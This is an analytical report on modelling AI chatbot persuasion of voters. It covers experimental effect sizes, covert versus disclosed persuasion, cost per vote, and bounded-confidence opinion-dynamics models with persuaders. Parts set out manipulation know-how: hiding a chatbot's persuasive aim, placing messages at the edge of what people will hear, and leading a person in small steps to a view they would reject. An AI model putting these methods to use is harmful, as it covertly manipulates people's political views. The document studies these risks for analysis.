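Experiments are unlikely to settle how the effects of repeated messages add up. Baum and colleagues began with 7,393 people and gave some of them articles about marijuana legalization in two successive weeks. They concluded that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of respondents. Such a test must compare the second article's effect on people who read the first with its effect on people who didn't. If the difference is a fifth of the effect of one article, detecting it as reliably as that effect takes at least 25 times as many people.

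The closest evidence on repeated AI persuasion comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the quiet persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

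If one standard deviation is 25 points, the open conversation had an effect of 9 points, similar to the large survey experiments, and the eight weeks had an effect of less than 1 point. At the retention rate above, an effect of 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks corresponds to a weekly dose of about 0.009 standard deviations, or a fortieth of the open conversation's effect.

The small number reflects both how often the topic came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. An analyst should multiply it by the share of the population using such a chatbot, but not by the share who engage, because the experiment already included people who rarely discussed the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to debate.

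### The price of hiding the aim

A hidden persuader has to hold back, which can offset any advantage it gains because people can't resist what they don't notice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep, and randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored without telling most of them. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people picked one. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% picked one. When they told it to persuade and hide that it was persuading, the figure was 40.7%.

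Concealment therefore removed more than half of the increase that persuasion had produced. But it also made the promoted books harder to spot, and the study's score for correctly spotting them fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the persuasion rate only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Choosing a book is a much smaller matter than changing a political opinion, and studies of disclosure in other settings have found different results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose reduced its effect by 6.8 points, while telling them only that it was an AI produced no similar reduction. People who knew the purpose argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. In *Just the Facts* (2026), on conspiracy beliefs, an advance warning reduced the effect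 by an estimated 1.8 points. The plausible range runs from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger, which does not rule out a sizeable reduction.

Modelers should therefore not assume that a covert campaign has the full effect of an open one. A chatbot that argues hard without admitting its purpose may keep most of that effect, but someone is more likely to notice. One that has to pass as neutral probably keeps much less.

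### Opponents and timing

If an opposing campaign has equally effective conversations with 3% of the electorate in the running example, it initially cancels 0.3 points of the shift. The net direct shift is then 0.2 points, which falls to about 0.07 after a month. If the opposing campaign also reaches 5%, the average shift is zero, but individuals have still changed their minds and the distance between groups may have changed.

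Timing can give one side an advantage even when both make the same effort. Suppose both sides have conversations with 5% of voters, one side four weeks before the election and the other one week before. With steady decay, the early campaign's effect on polling day is 0.17 points and the late campaign's is 0.38, a net advantage of 0.21 points for the late campaign.

Subtracting one total from the other assumes that neither campaign changes the other's effect. But the campaigns may reach the same undecided people, and someone who has heard the case for a policy may respond differently to the case against it. Subtraction is most reliable when few people hear from both sides. A model of saturated campaigning in a swing state would need an estimate of the combined effect on people who hear both, which the large experiments described here did not measure.

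### Cost per vote

Chen and colleagues used their recruitment trials to estimate the cost of a vote. They took the lasting effect of a conversation to be 5 percentage points, so that 20 conversations produce one additional supporter, and counted that supporter as a vote. This overstates the result, because the survey question was about college tuition fees for undocumented immigrants.

When participants were not paid, $199.74 of advertising produced 55 conversations, which cost $3.68 each including running the model, or $74 per vote. Offering people a dollar lowered the cost per vote to $53, and recruiting from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research, lowered it to $48. By the same method, persuading people through YouTube advertisements cost $100 per vote. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the paper gives a range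 of $48 to $75 for AI.

AI may not be cheaper than advertising, because these figures depend on how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to a YouTube advertisement. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video and assumed that the chatbot kept 100% of its effect. Using the median instead lowers the YouTube price from $100 to about $7 per vote. Advertising becomes cheaper than even the $48 option once a video keeps a little over 2% of its effect.

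Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the chatbot may be too favourable, and note that Prolific participants were more willing to engage with it than people who came from Meta. The $53 figure also includes people who wrote only one message. Counting only those who wrote at least two raises it to about $73.

Prolific, the cheapest source, would run out first because it had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A campaign would probably get fewer, because people tend to respond more readily to a university. A month of YouTube advertising would yield 21,000 votes under the 1% assumption and about 294,000 using the experts' median.

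Newer models may compare more favorably with campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, whereas the 2025 study had found them about equal. Doubling the effect of each conversation halves the cost per vote, but it doesn't increase the number of people who start one.

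### The argument that exposure matters more

The factors in the formula multiply, so doubling the individual effect raises the direct total as much as doubling the number of people who engage. The case for concentrating on exposure is that it varies more in practice. According to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The individual effects estimated in the previous section are consistent with this, since the largest was about eight times the smallest.

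Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, applies the argument to AI in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon considers being persuasive the easy part, getting someone's attention difficult, and changing a view they already hold harder still. The claim about attention fits the response rates of around 1%. The claim about existing views fits well-known candidates better than policy issues, on which people who initially disagreed moved further than average.

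Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. He accepts that AI can beat champion debaters, as it did in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but calls the setting "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have volunteered their attention, and he sees their willingness to take part as a sign that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

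Tadepalli's main evidence is the 2026 midterm elections in the United States. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. He argues that if the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

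This is good evidence against very large effects. It is weaker evidence about conversations, because most of the spending went on non-interactive advertisements, and posting on social media from fake accounts is also different from conversation. A party can lose heavily even if its advertisements helped. And when polls miss by four points for other reasons, nobody can tell whether a half-point effect also contributed.

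### Where exposure could come from

Voters have begun to approach chatbots themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who was torn over the mayoral primary and asked Anthropic's Claude how best to stop one of the candidates. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent. Someone who asks for advice is already giving the chatbot the attention that a campaign would have to buy, so an analyst can't use a response rate of 1% to model this route.

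Unlike a campaign, a chatbot giving this kind of advice may recommend different candidates to different people. It becomes an outside persuader with a fixed aim if the company that runs it, or someone else, can tilt its answers in one direction. Parties may already have some influence over the answers. A study covered by NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that chatbots were more likely to give a coherent account of a party's position when the party had framed the issue consistently in its campaign material, official records and press coverage. Both parties can make their framing more consistent, so their efforts may partly cancel out.

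A tilted assistant would reach a huge number of people but, judging by the eight-week trial, have a small effect on each. If half the electorate used one, the direct total would be 0.5 × 0.034, or 0.017 standard deviations. Open conversations with 5% of the electorate give 0.05 × 0.36, or 0.018. An assistant with "little effect" per person can therefore match the running example if it reaches enough people. The comparison is rough because Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed, which would push the two sides towards each other if everyone used it. A chatbot that pushed everyone in the same direction might have a different effect.

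Campaigns are also still learning to use AI texting. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number use it, including the campaign of Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI". Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. More campaigns will send more messages, and response rates could fall as a result. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

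### How large a test would have to be

When the expected effect is this small, failing to see it is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose a researcher randomly divides voters into two groups, lets the campaign contact only one of them, and later surveys everybody. If 5% of the contacted group have a conversation, the average difference between the groups is 0.5 points at first and 0.17 after a month. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the researcher would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the first difference, and about 350,000 for the second. Asking people's opinions beforehand would reduce those numbers, but they would still be larger than the sample in an ordinary poll.

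The experiment can be much smaller if the researcher compares only people who reply. The AI would discuss the election with a random half of them and a neutral subject with the rest. About 100 people in each half would be enough to detect a 10-point effect, provided that they all answered a survey afterwards. The campaign already knows its response rate, so the researcher can multiply that rate by the measured effect to get the total direct effect, without having to detect a half-point effect in a survey of the whole electorate.

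## Choosing an update rule: bounded confidence and an outside persuader

Once a campaign has changed some people's minds, the update rule determines what happens to everybody else. Under DeGroot averaging, nobody ever stops listening, so a persuader who keeps repeating one message eventually wins everyone over, which is implausible. If everyone gives the persuader a weight of 0.1, the largest distance between anyone's opinion and the persuader's position shrinks by at least a tenth every round. After 22 rounds, less than a tenth of that distance is left. With a weight of only 0.01, this takes about ten times as many rounds.

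Under bounded confidence, people stop listening to opinions too far from their own, so a persuader can lose people by pushing too hard.

### The two standard rules

Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, have everyone update at the same time. Each person looks at all the opinions within a distance ε of their own and moves to the average:

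$$N_i(t) = \{\, j : |x_j(t) - x_i(t)| \le \varepsilon \,\}, \qquad x_i(t+1) = \frac{\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t)}{|N_i(t)|}$$

$N_i(t)$ is the set of people whom person $i$ takes seriously in round $t$, including person $i$, and $|N_i(t)|$ is their number. The update is still an average, but the weights change as people's opinions change. Someone whose opinion moves out of person $i$'s range immediately loses all influence on $i$.

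In the other rule, which Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, introduced, people meet in random pairs. If two people's opinions differ by less than ε, each moves part of the way towards the other:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \mu\,[x_j(t) - x_i(t)], \qquad x_j(t+1) = x_j(t) + \mu\,[x_i(t) - x_j(t)]$$

If two people's opinions differ by more than ε, neither changes. Otherwise, each moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the gap, where μ lies between 0 and 0.5. With μ = 0.2, people at 0.4 and 0.6 move to 0.44 and 0.56, and with μ = 0.5 they meet in the middle. Researchers usually call this the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule. According to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), ε generally determines how many groups form and how large they are, while μ affects how long they take to form.

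*Communication regimes in opinion dynamics* (Urbig and Lorenz, 2007) covers both rules with one model and varies how many people communicate at once. That number affects the outcome. With ε = 0.15, a run of the Hegselmann-Krause rule with 625 random starting opinions ended in two camps, while a run of the pairwise rule with 1,000 people in *The charm of independent voters* (2025) ended in three.

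The rules also differ in whether they can change the population's average. Under the pairwise rule, two people who meet move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the average doesn't change. The multiplier after a one-off push is therefore exactly 1, no matter whom the persuader reached. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule the average can change, because one person may be listening to three others while one of those three is listening to ten.

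### Five people and a small change in ε

Take five people with opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and apply the Hegselmann-Krause rule with two different bounds.

| Round | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73, 0.85 |
| 2 | no further change | 0.21, 0.31, 0.50, 0.69, 0.79 |
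| 3 | | 0.34, 0.34, 0.50, 0.66, 0.66 |
| 4 | | 0.39, 0.39, 0.50, 0.61, 0.61 |
| 5 | | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

With ε = 0.25, the person in the middle hears nobody because the nearest neighbours are 0.3 away. Each outer pair merges, which leaves gaps of 0.35 between the three groups, too wide for any further change. With ε = 0.31, the people at 0.2 and 0.8 can hear the person in the middle, so they move inward and the outermost people follow.

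Any bound ε from 0.10 to just under 0.30 produces the same three groups, while a bound of 0.30 produces full agreement. An analyst who estimated ε as 0.28, give or take 0.05, could not say which of the two would result, even if they knew everyone's opinion exactly.

Larger populations behave similarly. Hegselmann and Krause simulated 625 people under three different bounds, using the same set of random starting opinions each time. At ε = 0.01, 38 separate opinions survived. At 0.15 there were two camps, and at 0.25 everybody agreed. They then ran 50 random starts at each of 40 values of ε and found that the typical outcome changes quite suddenly from two camps to a single central group at around 0.25.

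Camps can form even when everyone starts within reach of a neighbour. People at the ends of the scale hear others on one side only, so they move inward first and cluster together. These clusters draw in people from the sparser region nearer the middle, until too few remain there to connect the two sides. For example, six people at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with ε = 0.2 start as an unbroken chain but end up in two groups of three, at about 0.33 and 0.67. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, such a split is permanent unless an outside influence closes it.

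The five people respond differently again if they meet in pairs. With ε = 0.31 and μ = 0.5, they can never all agree. If the person at 0.5 meets the person at 0.2 first, both move to 0.35, which is too far from 0.8 for them to ever interact with the person there. The group ends in two or three camps, depending on who meets whom.

A one-off conversation can matter a lot near one of these boundaries and very little elsewhere. With ε = 0.25 and the Hegselmann-Krause rule, if an AI system moves the middle person from 0.50 to 0.46, that person is still more than 0.25 from everyone else. The final change in the average therefore equals the direct total, and the multiplier is 1. If the system moves that person to 0.44 instead, the person at 0.2 is close enough to listen. Three people merge at 0.24 and the other two stay at 0.85. The direct total is −0.012 and the final change is −0.017, a multiplier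 of about 1.4. This 0.06 push is smaller than the 0.094 that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for an average conversation about policy.

The bound can be wider in one direction than in the other. When Hegselmann and Krause let everyone take account of more distant opinions on one side, the final average moved towards that side. If the five people take account of opinions up to 0.31 above their own but only 0.25 below, two end at 0.21 and three at 0.78, and the average rises from 0.50 to 0.55 without any outside persuader. Under this rule, an AI system that made people more willing to hear one side could shift a population's average opinion without stating a position.

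*Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) also points out that a program may misjudge whether two opinions are exactly ε apart, because ordinary programs store decimals such as 0.2 only approximately. In the five-person example with ε = 0.30, exact arithmetic brings everyone to 0.5. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.5 minus 0.2 gives 0.3, but 0.8 minus 0.5 gives a very slightly larger number. The person in the middle then hears only the lower side, and the program ends with three people at 0.26 and two at 0.85. Random starting opinions make such errors much less likely, because two people are almost never exactly ε apart.

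### A persuader with one constant message

A persuader that sends everyone the same message in every round is easy to add to the Hegselmann-Krause rule. Let $R$ be its position and $k$ its weight, so that it counts as much as $k$ people. Anyone within ε of $R$ now moves to

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{kR + \sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t)}{k + |N_i(t)|}$$

Everyone else follows the old rule.

With a bound of 0.31, the five people would agree on 0.5 if left alone. Now suppose a persuader at 1 with a weight of 1 joins them. It reaches the people at 0.8 and 0.9 directly, and at first its pull on them roughly cancels the pull of the others. These two draw the middle person up to 0.54. But the two lowest people are also moving up, and in round 4 both come within the middle person's reach and pull that person back down to 0.49. The nearest person above is now at 0.81, which is 0.32 away, so the two no longer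 influence each other. The persuader takes the top two to 1, and the other three settle at 0.42.

The persuader has succeeded as measured by the average, which rose from 0.50 to 0.65, but it would lose a referendum by three votes to two. The three people it failed to persuade are at 0.42, further from its position than the 0.50 they would have held without it, because it moved the two people who would have drawn them upward too far away to influence them.

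A two-person example helps show the effect of the persuader's strength. Dana starts at 0.5 and Eli at 0.7, with ε = 0.25 and a persuader at 0.9. Eli is close enough to be influenced by both Dana and the persuader, while Dana is close enough to be influenced only by Eli. Without the persuader, both would settle at 0.6.

| Round | Weight 0.2: Dana, Eli | Weight 2: Dana, Eli | Weight 20: Dana, Eli |
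|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.700 | 0.500, 0.700 | 0.500, 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.627 | 0.600, 0.750 | 0.600, 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.614, 0.614 | 0.675, 0.788 | 0.600, 0.899 |
| 3 | 0.614, 0.614 | 0.816, 0.816 | 0.600, 0.900 |
| Long run | 0.614, 0.614 | 0.900, 0.900 | 0.600, 0.900 |

With a weight of 0.2, the persuader pulls too weakly to hold Eli, who moves towards Dana and out of its reach. With a weight of 2, it raises Eli slowly enough for Dana to follow, and by round 3 it can influence Dana too. With a weight of 20, Eli jumps to 0.873 in a single round, while Dana has reached only 0.6 and is now too far away for anyone to influence. The persuader wins over both people at any weight between 0.4 and 10, but only Eli at higher weights.

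Hegselmann's *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* found the same pattern in a population of 50 ordinary people and between 1 and 50 "radicals", who all hold the opinion 0.9 and never change it. For some values of ε, adding radicals steadily reduced the number of ordinary people who ended up at 0.9. For others, a few radicals won over nobody, slightly more won over everybody, and adding still more reduced the number again. A group of radicals has the same effect as one charismatic leader whose opinion is counted several times. Hegselmann and Krause's later paper, *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders*, models both as constant signals. An AI system that always argues for the same position also fits that description.

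Hegselmann also let closed-mindedness spread. Radicals have a confidence bound of zero, and in this version ordinary people average both the opinions and the confidence bounds of those they listen to. People under the radicals' influence therefore become less willing to listen to anyone, including the people who would have passed the radical view on to them. This generally reduced the number who ended up radical. The results come from a single run for each combination of ε and number of radicals, always with ordinary people spaced evenly along the scale. Hegselmann says this spacing could hide effects of the uneven clusters found in random populations. The two-person example shows that the mechanism needs neither a large group nor regular spacing, but the exact numbers at which a population switches probably don't apply to other cases.

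A more extreme message can also fail because it is too far from everyone's opinion to influence them. If the persuader in the two-person example argues for 1 instead of 0.9, its message is 0.3 away from Eli's opinion and reaches nobody, whatever its weight. Between these cases, a more extreme message pulls harder on the people who still hear it, but fewer people hear it.

An analyst can use the measured effects to set the weight $k$. In the earlier calculation, a weight of 0.188 on the persuader's position reproduced the average effect of a policy conversation. Someone who averages ten opinions, including their own, gives the persuader that weight if $k / (k + 10) = 0.188$, or $k \approx 2.3$. With only two opinions, $k \approx 0.5$. We can't tell from the experiments how many rounds of discussion people have with each other between AI conversations, and the two-person example depends heavily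 on that number.

These results all depend on the assumption that people ignore the AI when its opinion is too far from theirs, as they ignore each other. If Dana listened to the persuader at any distance, the weight of 20 would bring both people almost to 0.9 in one round, and a stronger persuader would always do at least as well as a weaker one in this example. The large policy experiments give some reason to doubt the assumption for AI conversations, since people who initially disagreed moved further than average. Whether people have a confidence bound at all needs separate evidence. A careful analyst would run the model both ways, with the bound applying to the AI and with it applying only between people.

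### Two persuaders

Under bounded confidence, adding an opposing persuader can split a population that would have agreed, or hold together one that the first persuader would have won over. Its effect can therefore go beyond cancelling part of the first campaign's.

Suppose two persuaders at $R_1$ and $R_2$, with weights $k_1$ and $k_2$, are close enough for the same people to hear both. Those people come together at a point $x^*$ where the two pulls balance:

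$$x^* = \frac{k_1 R_1 + k_2 R_2}{k_1 + k_2}$$

With equally strong persuaders at 0.4 and 0.6, people's opinions settle at 0.5. If the persuader at 0.6 has three times the weight of the other, opinions settle at 0.55. Neither persuader brings anyone to its exact position, so an analyst counting converts would report that both campaigns failed, even though the stronger one moved the average.

Persuaders at opposite ends of the scale can split a population that would otherwise agree. In simulations with 200 people and ε = 0.5, everyone agrees near the centre when there is no persuader, but stubborn groups at 0 and 1 each win half the population if neither group is small. If only one group is large, it can win everyone. With ε = 0.2, a group at 1 wins very few people if it has fewer than 15 members, 70 to 80 if it has about 40, and only 40 to 50 if it is much larger. At this ε, the size of the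 opposing group at 0 hardly matters, because few people are within the indirect reach of both groups.

*Characteristics of successful opinion leaders in a bounded confidence model* (2016) reports a similar result for competing leaders. A leader whose opinion counts for more can attract fewer followers when people's confidence bound is low.

The best position for a campaign therefore depends on where its opponent stands. With ε = 0.2 and 40 members on each side, a group at 0.7 wins about 110 of the 200 people when its opponent is at 0.2, and none when its opponent is at 0.5. Moving towards the centre usually gains followers until the two groups start to reach the same people, and then both can lose all their followers. A campaign that planned its message without knowing its opponent's could easily choose a position past that point.

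### The campaign problem

A persuader that can change its message can move people in steps to a view they would at first have ignored. In the example with Dana and Eli, a message of 1 influences neither of them. But a persuader with a weight of 2 that argues for 0.9 brings both to 0.816 in three rounds, and can then switch to a message of 1 and bring them to 1.

Hegselmann, König and colleagues ask how well a persuader could do by choosing its message each round, which they call the campaign problem. In their test case, 11 voters start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with ε = 0.15. One strategic agent, with the weight of a single voter, states one opinion per round, and every voter within ε of that opinion takes it as sincere. The agent aims to have as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625 on a fixed date, up to ten rounds away, because voters in that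 range would choose a party at 0.5 over rivals at 0.25 and 0.75. Three voters start in that range.

The researchers picked these numbers because they looked easy. They proved that a campaign can win at most four voters in two rounds, five in three rounds, and six in four to six rounds. In seven to nine rounds, the best plans they found win eight voters, but they could not rule out a plan that wins all 11. In ten rounds, a plan can win all 11.

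With DeGroot averaging and equal weights, the same software solved the problem in seconds, and all 11 voters were in the target range after any number of rounds. The difficulty comes from the confidence bound. A message pulls harder on a voter the further away it is, up to a distance of ε, where the pull drops to zero. The message that moves a voter most is therefore right at the edge of what that voter will listen to, so a tiny change in it can lose the voter and any later effects of moving them.

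As a result, a small change to a very good plan may make it very bad. Search methods that start from a decent plan and improve it step by step therefore work poorly. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its most successful plans, won at most nine voters in ten rounds. Planning only three to five rounds ahead won at most eight, because the best ten-round campaign includes moves that look poor in the short run. Searches did better when each round's move had to either pull one chosen voter as hard as possible or aim at the centre of the target. With 12 choices per round, this restriction still leaves about 62 billion ten-round plans.

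A longer campaign doesn't always win more voters, either. In one of the random cases that Hegselmann and colleagues tried, the most voters a campaign could get into the target range was five after two rounds, three after three rounds, and seven after four. Voters keep influencing one another during the campaign, so some of those in the target range after one round will have left it by the next.

This is a reason to doubt claims that real campaigns can control opinion precisely. The agent in the campaign problem knows exactly what every voter thinks, the value of ε and the rule that people follow. Even so, one of the researchers' early plans seemed to win ten voters but won only four when they replaced ordinary computer arithmetic with exact fractions. Survey answers contain far larger errors than computer rounding does. A persuader could allow for error by aiming slightly inside the edge,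 but aiming at a distance of 0.12 instead of 0.15 reduces the pull by a fifth.

Rough steering is much easier. Hegselmann and colleagues proved that a patient agent can eventually win everyone if all the starting opinions, and the target, are at least ε from the ends of the scale. The agent places its message a distance ε above the lowest voter and repeats this until all the voters are within ε of one another. It then leads them to the target together. With $n$ voters, this takes at most

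$$\frac{2n+1}{\varepsilon} + 2$$

rounds, which is about 155 for 11 voters and ε = 0.15. For 1,000 voters the limit is over 13,000, because the agent still has only one voter's weight, but a persuader with more weight would be faster. The procedure needs no long-range planning, although it does need an up-to-date estimate of where the lowest voter is.

The difficulty of finding the best plan is thus weak protection against a persuader that will settle for a good one. Eight voters out of 11 is well above the three who started in the target range. The campaign problem also allows only one public message per round, so we can learn little from it about a system that can send each person a different message.

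### An early model with language models

*Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Hegselmann-Krause rule to a population in which some people use an AI system. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Non-users listen only to other people. Partial reliers listen to other people, and also to the AI if its opinion is within their confidence bound. Full reliers adopt the AI's opinion at once and listen to nobody else.

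The AI has a single opinion, $x_{\text{AI}}$, which never changes and is the same for every user. For a partial relier within reach of it, the rule is

$$x_j(t+1) = s_j\, x_j(t) + (1 - s_j)\, \frac{\sum_i a_i\, x_i(t) + a_{\text{AI}}\, x_{\text{AI}}}{\sum_i a_i + a_{\text{AI}}}$$

where the sums run over the people within person $j$'s bound. The number $s_j$ is person $j$'s stubbornness, which the model draws at random between 0 and 1. A person's authority, $a_i$, is the share of the population they have links to. Li and colleagues set the AI's authority to 1, the highest value a person could have, because the AI could in principle talk to everybody. The model also includes random events that shift some people's opinions.

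They ran 7,986 combinations of the confidence bound, the AI's opinion and the shares of the three kinds of user, with 100 simulations for each. In their best-known result, opinion diversity is 38.6% higher when everyone partly relies on the AI than when nobody uses it. They measure diversity as the standard deviation of people's final opinions, which was 0.370 with partial reliance, 0.267 without AI and exactly 0 with full reliance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first two figures would be 0.185 and 0.134.

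The first two figures are averages over 121 settings, which combine 11 confidence bounds with 11 AI opinions from −1 to 1. Every setting counts equally, so an AI at either extreme counts as much as a neutral one, which probably explains much of the increase. In the paper's benchmark population, the spread was smallest when the AI's opinion was neutral and grew as it moved towards either end. The five people with ε = 0.31 behave the same way. A persuader at 0.5 leaves them all at 0.5, while one at 1 splits them and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 0.29. If most real AI systems gave fairly moderate answers, the 38.6% increase could shrink or even become a decrease.

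The result also may not show diversity, because a standard deviation rises when a population splits into two distant camps. Li and colleagues counted clusters of opinion too, and report significantly more of them with no reliance or partial reliance than with full reliance. That doesn't establish that partial reliance produces a wider range of views than no AI at all.

The paper also recommends roughly 4:12:1 as the ratio of non-users to partial reliers to full reliers, which matches the average mix in the simulations with the most clusters. But the confidence bound in those simulations was 0, so neither non-users nor partial reliers took in any opinion that differed from their own. Because the two groups followed the same rule, the ratio between them cannot have kept opinions apart, and it is no guide to how many people should use AI.

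Li and colleagues tested a remedy for biased AI output. They fixed the AI's opinion at −1 and, in about one round in ten, added two people with fixed opinions that were opposite to the AI's, neutral or random. All three versions reduced the population's shift towards the AI, as expected from the results for competing persuaders. The size of the reduction depends on how many such people the modeler adds and how much authority they have, so the tests are more informative about the model than about policy.

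None of the parameters comes from data on how people use chatbots. The model's assumptions most clearly determine the finding that full reliance eliminates disagreement, because every full relier copies the same number. If the AI instead repeated each user's opinion back, full reliers would keep their starting opinions. Li and colleagues spread those evenly between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation under full reliance would be about 0.58 instead of 0.

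## Representing the tailoring: what changes when each person gets a different message

Under bounded confidence, a persuader with one public message has to give up on influencing some people, because a bolder message moves people further but influences fewer of them. An AI system that holds private conversations can avoid this tradeoff by sending each person a different message.

### Leading someone in steps

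A person whose opinion is 0.3 and who ignores any opinion more than 0.2 from their own will ignore an AI system that broadcasts 0.9 to everybody. If the analyst represents arguments that suit the person better as a larger weight on the message, the person will still ignore it, because messages outside the 0.2 bound get no weight at all.

Suppose instead that the system always argues for a position 0.15 above the person's current opinion, and that each message closes half of the gap:

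$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.15 = x(t) + 0.075$$

| Step | Position argued for | Person's opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.750 |

After six steps the person is at 0.75, close enough for the original message of 0.9 to work. The system leads everyone to the same position, so this still counts as tailoring to the person, even though each message states a position nearer the receiver's own to keep them listening.

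Private messages also make the campaign problem much easier. Hegselmann and colleagues proved that a public campaign can win at most six of their 11 voters in six rounds. If the agent instead sends each voter a separate message with the same weight, all 11 are in the target range after six rounds, the outermost at about 0.39 and 0.61. Each message is 0.15 closer to the centre than the voter's own opinion, but never past 0.5, and the voters still average with their neighbours. The agent does no planning, but it has to know roughly where each voter stands, which a chatbot can find out by asking.

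### Refusals, lapses and friends

The example assumes that the person accepts every message, keeps every gain and hears nothing from friends. It also treats 0.075 as a small step, although that is 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, close to the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025 for a whole conversation. The six steps are therefore more like six conversations than six messages within one. They total 45 points, while even people who disagreed at the start and faced the most persuasive AI moved only 26.1 points on average.

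Adding more steps to one conversation may not work. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) followed people's debates with a chatbot one message at a time. The share of people who shifted after a reply fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further exchange.

If reaching 0.75 requires a person to accept six conversations in a row, 53% of people get there when each conversation has a 90% chance of being accepted, and 26% when the chance is 80%. These figures assume one refusal ends the process. If a refusal only wastes a turn, people with an 80% chance need 7.5 attempts on average.

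In the model, distance is the only reason to refuse a message. Chen and colleagues treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps, and acceptance can depend on what people think of the persuader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people about the chatbot's persuasive purpose weakened its effect on all 60 policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that a chatbot was less persuasive on economic policy when people thought it was politically biased. Such suspicion probably carries over between conversations, so someone who realizes during the second conversation what the chatbot is doing may well refuse the other four.

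People may not need small steps. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic with a chatbot that took a fixed side. Participants rated the chatbot as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they moved further when it didn't. Some of that difference is probably an artefact, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time, and the study had no comparison group without a conversation. Still, the result agrees with the large policy experiments, where people who initially disagreed moved furthest. If distance doesn't stop people listening to an AI, staging is unnecessary, because a single message at 0.9 that closes half the gap takes the person from 0.3 to 0.6.

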